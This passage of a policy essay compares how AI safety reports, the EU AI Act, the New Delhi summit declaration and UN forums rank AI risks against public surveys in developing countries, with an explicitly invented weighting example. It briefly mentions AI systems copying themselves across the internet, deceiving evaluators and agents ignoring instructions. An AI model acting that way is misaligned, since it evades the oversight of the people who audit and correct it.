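The procedure fails at the second step for the two risks without a match. Both are among the risks that advocates such as Orembo say get too much of the world's attention.

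Some risks in the surveys are also missing from the safety report. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Partly to complement the UN scientific panel's work, they left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. Yet Indian respondents to Google's survey ranked data privacy second of eight concerns. Giving India more weight would not make privacy a higher priority in the report, because the report no longer covers it.

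The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, covers a different list of risks. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for AI in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Companies must also label deepfakes, and developers have extra duties if their general-purpose models pose what the Act calls "risks of large-scale harm". Much of this concerns what Orembo calls deployment risks, so the gap between official priorities and African concerns looks smaller when the comparison uses the Act instead of the safety report. Neither document would do much for a worker who loses a job to lawful automation, because the safety report makes no policy recommendations and the Act doesn't restrict replacing workers with AI.

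### An invented example

Suppose that people name the one AI risk their government should deal with first. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Job loss | Loss of control | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Developing countries | 40% | 22% | 38% |

If developing countries carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined percentages are

loss of control = 35(1 − *w*) + 22*w* = 35 − 13*w*

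scams = 25(1 − *w*) + 38*w* = 25 + 13*w*.

Scams and loss of control are equal when *w* = 10/26, or about 38 percent, and scams rank higher when *w* is above that. Job loss stays first whatever the weights, because both groups give it 40 percent.

Several weights are defensible, and they fall on both sides of the threshold.

| Basis for the weights | Developing countries' share | Loss of control | Scams |
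|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest AI clusters | At most 25% | At least 31.8% | At most 28.3% |
| Seats on the UN scientific panel | 42.5% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| One vote per UN member | About 67% | 26.3% | 33.7% |
| Population | About 83% | 24.2% | 35.8% |

The United Nations lists 17 of its panel's 40 members (42.5 percent) under countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, including two under China. If members from rich countries replaced two of the 17, the share would fall to 37.5 percent and loss of control would return to second place. The panel's members don't vote on the public's worries, but the calculation shows that a few seats can change the ranking when two risks are close.

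Survey errors matter as much as the weights. If the true figures for developing countries were 25 percent for loss of control and 35 percent for scams, each only three points from the figures above, the threshold would rise from 38 to 50 percent. Weighting by seats on the panel would then leave loss of control second.

A single weight for all developing countries also obscures the choice of how to weight each country within the group. Weighting by population would make India and China about two-fifths of the developing-country figure, while weighting countries equally would give them no more influence than Fiji and Bhutan.

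### The same test with real figures

No published survey of the public has real shares for this example. Such a survey would have to ask people in many countries for their first choice from a list that includes loss of control, and publish the answers by country.

The UN advisory body's 2024 poll of experts does allow a partial test, with average ratings instead of first choices. Western experts rated false information 0.25 points above the use of AI in armed conflict. Experts from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, averaged together, rated armed conflict 0.088 points above false information. Armed conflict therefore takes first place once the non-Western experts carry more than

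0.25 / (0.25 + 0.088) = 74 percent

of the weight. In the poll itself they made up just under half of the respondents, so false information came first. One vote per country would put armed conflict first, since only 29 of the UN's 193 members belong to the Western group. The 0.088-point gap could easily be due to chance, though. Loss of control stays below both at every weight.

Even if most participants ranked armed conflict as the top AI risk, that might change little at the UN's main forum on AI, because a forum's mandate can keep a risk off its agenda. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres said the forum was about civilian AI, although he also called for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control. States discuss those weapons elsewhere.

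### India's AI Impact Summit

Participation has widened a good deal since 2024, so any change in the agenda can be checked. According to a regional breakdown reproduced by the consulting firm CAS Strategies, 118 countries were party to none of seven sampled governance initiatives. They included 48 of 54 African countries and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

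India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South. The 2023 Bletchley declaration singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier AI risks, while also recognising concerns such as fairness and privacy.

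The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes:

- access to AI resources such as computing power
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- access for social empowerment
- skills
- energy efficiency and resilience

The text doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". It doesn't mention loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, deepfakes or false information. The passage on skills mentions retraining workers but not job losses. Under every theme, the signatories only recognise or take note of voluntary initiatives.

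The signatories dropped loss of control and misuse, which were in the Bletchley declaration, and moved access to the top. The priority on access is close to what LaForge wanted for "missed use". But the signatories didn't replace the dropped risks with the fears that surveys find in developing countries, such as job loss in Indonesia and scams in South Africa, neither of which the declaration mentions.

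Developing countries account for only part of this. The first list of endorsers includes the EU, a UN agricultural fund and 87 countries, among them the United States, Britain and China. Nigeria was not on it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 endorsers. A text acceptable to so many governments will tend to avoid naming harms that would require someone to act.

India's government still supported work on extreme risks. In a foreword to the safety report published the same month, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, endorsed tests for dangerous capabilities and asked for fair access to computing power and data. The government evidently saw no need to choose between these aims, though only one of them appeared in the summit's declaration.

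### The UN's Global Dialogue

Far more countries took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. Only 75 UN members had been party to any of the seven initiatives, so if all 163 delegations came from UN members, at least 88 of the 118 previously absent countries must have attended.

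The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only type of participant to put capacity-building first, while most other types, such as companies and civil society groups, put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to develop and govern AI.

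This is the best evidence so far that governments have different priorities from other participants, but it doesn't show a difference between rich and poor countries, since ITU gives no breakdown by income. Participants also chose themes rather than risks. A form that the OECD (2026) completed let them select up to four, from a list that included capacity-building, human rights and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". A person worried about cloned voices and a person worried about uncontrollable machines would both have ticked the last of these.

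Groups from developing countries asked for more than AI capacity. The Global South Alliance's submission, in Data Privacy Brasil's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), called for stronger accountability for large technology companies, protection for workers, and money for audits suited to local conditions. A second submission, summarised in CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, adds concerns about data extraction, surveillance, the conditions of gig and data workers, and imported systems that nobody in the country can audit. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, instead focused on financing and capacity.

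Safety had a place on the agenda as one of United Nations organisers' four proposed groups of topics. It is less visible in the outcome. The Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of growing agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI's promise has to be weighed against its wide-ranging implications.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment.
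- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Child protection is the only item on this list that addresses a specific harm. Guterres had made it central to his opening speech, proposing that companies test any system a child can access, block sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. His four priorities also included common standards for frontier systems, so addressing loss of control and large-scale misuse had the UN secretary-general's support, even though neither risk appears among the four areas of agreement.

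The submissions' influence on any of this is hard to judge. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups, helped organise an event in Geneva where participants complained that nobody explains how such input affects outcomes. They also saw inclusion as largely symbolic. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be a better test if the organisers published the submissions' priorities by country and showed which ones changed the text.

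### The scientific panel and national strategies

The UN panel's preliminary report shows that a body with many members from developing countries can widen a list of risks without dropping the extreme ones. Its section on AI agents starts with loss of control, and the report also covers cyberattacks and the misuse of biotechnology. It adds the concentration of power, neglected languages, the sexual abuse of children, and chatbots that flatter users into delusion.

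| Document | Fraud and false information | Job loss | Large-scale misuse | Loss of control | Prominent additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| New Delhi declaration | No | Only as a need for retraining | No | No | Access, skills, energy |
| Dialogue's areas of agreement | No | No | No | No | Capacity, children |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concentration of power, children, languages |

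The scientists on the panel have an easier task than diplomats, because the panel doesn't have to prescribe policy and no member has to endorse every point. Government delegations must agree to every line and may have to pay for what they agree to.

National strategies resemble the two diplomatic texts more than the panel's report. Fewer than a third of developing countries have such a strategy, according to the panel, and those that exist tend to be development plans. Minimising risks is one of five focus areas in the African Union's 2024 continental strategy. Nigeria's strategy starts with infrastructure, Brazil's 2024–2028 plan emphasises infrastructure, training and public services, and Indonesia's focuses on sectors such as health and food security.

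The risks that the safety report dropped in 2026 include privacy and bias, two of those that African national frameworks mention most. The report also does not list the power of foreign platforms, a concern of Kenya's government. Giving African governments more influence over the report might therefore add these three risks, but it would probably not put fraud or job loss ahead of the others, because the list already includes both and does not rank risks.

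### The case against following public rankings

Worry is an especially poor guide to the severity of rare dangers. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 50 million people. The average toll is 50,000 deaths a year, yet the chance that nothing happens for a whole decade is

0.999¹⁰ = 99 percent.

Before a pandemic caused with the help of AI, hardly anyone would meet a victim or read about one, so few would name the danger in a survey. Many of the same people would know someone who had lost money to a scammer. A government that simply followed their ranking would neglect the pandemic until it happened.

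Some of these dangers also cross borders, however people rank them. A pathogen released in one country can reach all the others, and an AI system that copied itself across the internet would not stay in one country. Because poorer countries have less capacity to limit the damage, people in Kenya could suffer more from an engineered pandemic than people in Canada, even if fewer Kenyans worry about it.

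Governments can also address some risks alone but not others. Kenya can make mobile-money companies delay suspicious transfers, but it can do almost nothing by itself about a dangerous model built in California. In 2025, private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models, according to the panel. Kenya's government could reasonably spend most of its budget for AI risks on fraud and still put loss of control first in international negotiations. A survey that only measures which risk worries people most can't distinguish these domestic priorities from international ones.

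Everyday harms can cross borders. Call-centre workers in Manila can lose their jobs because of decisions made in London, and a scammer may use a foreign model whose safeguards work badly in Swahili. Developing countries may well need international help with these harms too.

### The case for giving them weight

The pandemic calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows, so any ranking by expected deaths depends partly on whose estimate is used. People who agreed on the estimate could still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against losses that poor families suffer every week. AI researchers have no special claim to answer that question of values for others.

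People also know things about their own exposure that specialists elsewhere can miss. The panel notes that economic studies of AI are skewed towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. In countries where most people work informally, a study of company payrolls would leave out most of the people who might lose income. The panel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Anyone who lists risks by starting from what the newest models can do might easily give that harm too little attention.

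Surveys can reveal risks that are missing from the official list. *The Conversation* article that Stuff republished describes a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries and, for comparison, Britain. Among those who used AI daily, the biggest concerns were who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Neither is one of the eight risks in the safety report. Two-thirds of the respondents used AI every day, so the results are weak evidence about young people in general, and especially about those who are offline. Still, they suggest that broader participation could change which risks are on the list as well as their order.

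These arguments support using public rankings to help decide which everyday harms a country should tackle at home and to identify risks the specialists have left out. The rankings are poor evidence about the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

### When priorities compete

How risks are ranked matters less if governments can deal with several at once. In the invented example, job loss, scams and loss of control all have substantial support under any of the weights, so a government that can address all three does not need to know which ranks second.

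Some safeguards would reduce several risks at once. Testing a model in Hausa or Bengali could show whether it helps scammers and whether it gives dangerous biological instructions that it refuses to give in English. Independent auditors with access to a company's systems could look for biased credit decisions and for signs that a model deceives its evaluators. Mandatory reporting of serious incidents, which EU law will require for high-risk systems, would help regulators spot new kinds of fraud and agents that ignore instructions. For many countries, a shared regional institute could do this work at lower cost than a national one.

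None of these measures would do much about job loss, which needs retraining, unemployment benefits or new work. The public's ranking is relevant when a finance minister has to choose between funding a testing institute and funding a benefit scheme.

Access to AI can conflict with safety more directly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a hospital in Nairobi keep patient data in Kenya and adapt the software to local languages, and the foreign developer can't cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model or see how people use it. For today's weaker models, the benefits may easily outweigh the danger. For a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, people who prioritize missed use and people who prioritize large-scale misuse would reach opposite decisions about open release. The signatories in New Delhi supported open-source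 applications "where appropriate", which doesn't settle whether to release such a model.

Negotiators have limited time and money. Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. If donors took that money from budgets for safety testing, the two priorities would compete, but donors could equally require that part of the fund pay for testing.

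### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In most countries people trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust foreign powers. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 55 percent had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The medians were 53 percent for the EU, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

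Those medians come mostly from high-income countries, and people in parts of Asia and the Middle East rank the foreign powers differently. In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 43 percent in seven middle-income countries trusted China, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the EU, The News International reports. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The two sets of countries differ too much for the comparison to show that trust in China has risen. But the Pew researcher Moira Fagan told Euronews that views of China have become more favourable in many middle-income countries over the past year. Poushter and colleagues found that people who view a foreign power favourably are more likely to trust it on AI.

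The EU has the best-known binding law on AI, but that law may carry less authority with the public in these seven countries than in Europe. US rules would probably face similar doubts. A UN agreement might carry more authority, though none of these questions covered the UN.

When people have a lot of trust in their government, its officials can more easily speak for them in international talks, whether or not the officials share their worries. In India, where 71 percent have a lot of trust in their country to regulate AI, the government could prioritize access to computing power over concerns about job loss without much resistance. Brazil's government would find this harder because far fewer people trust it on AI.
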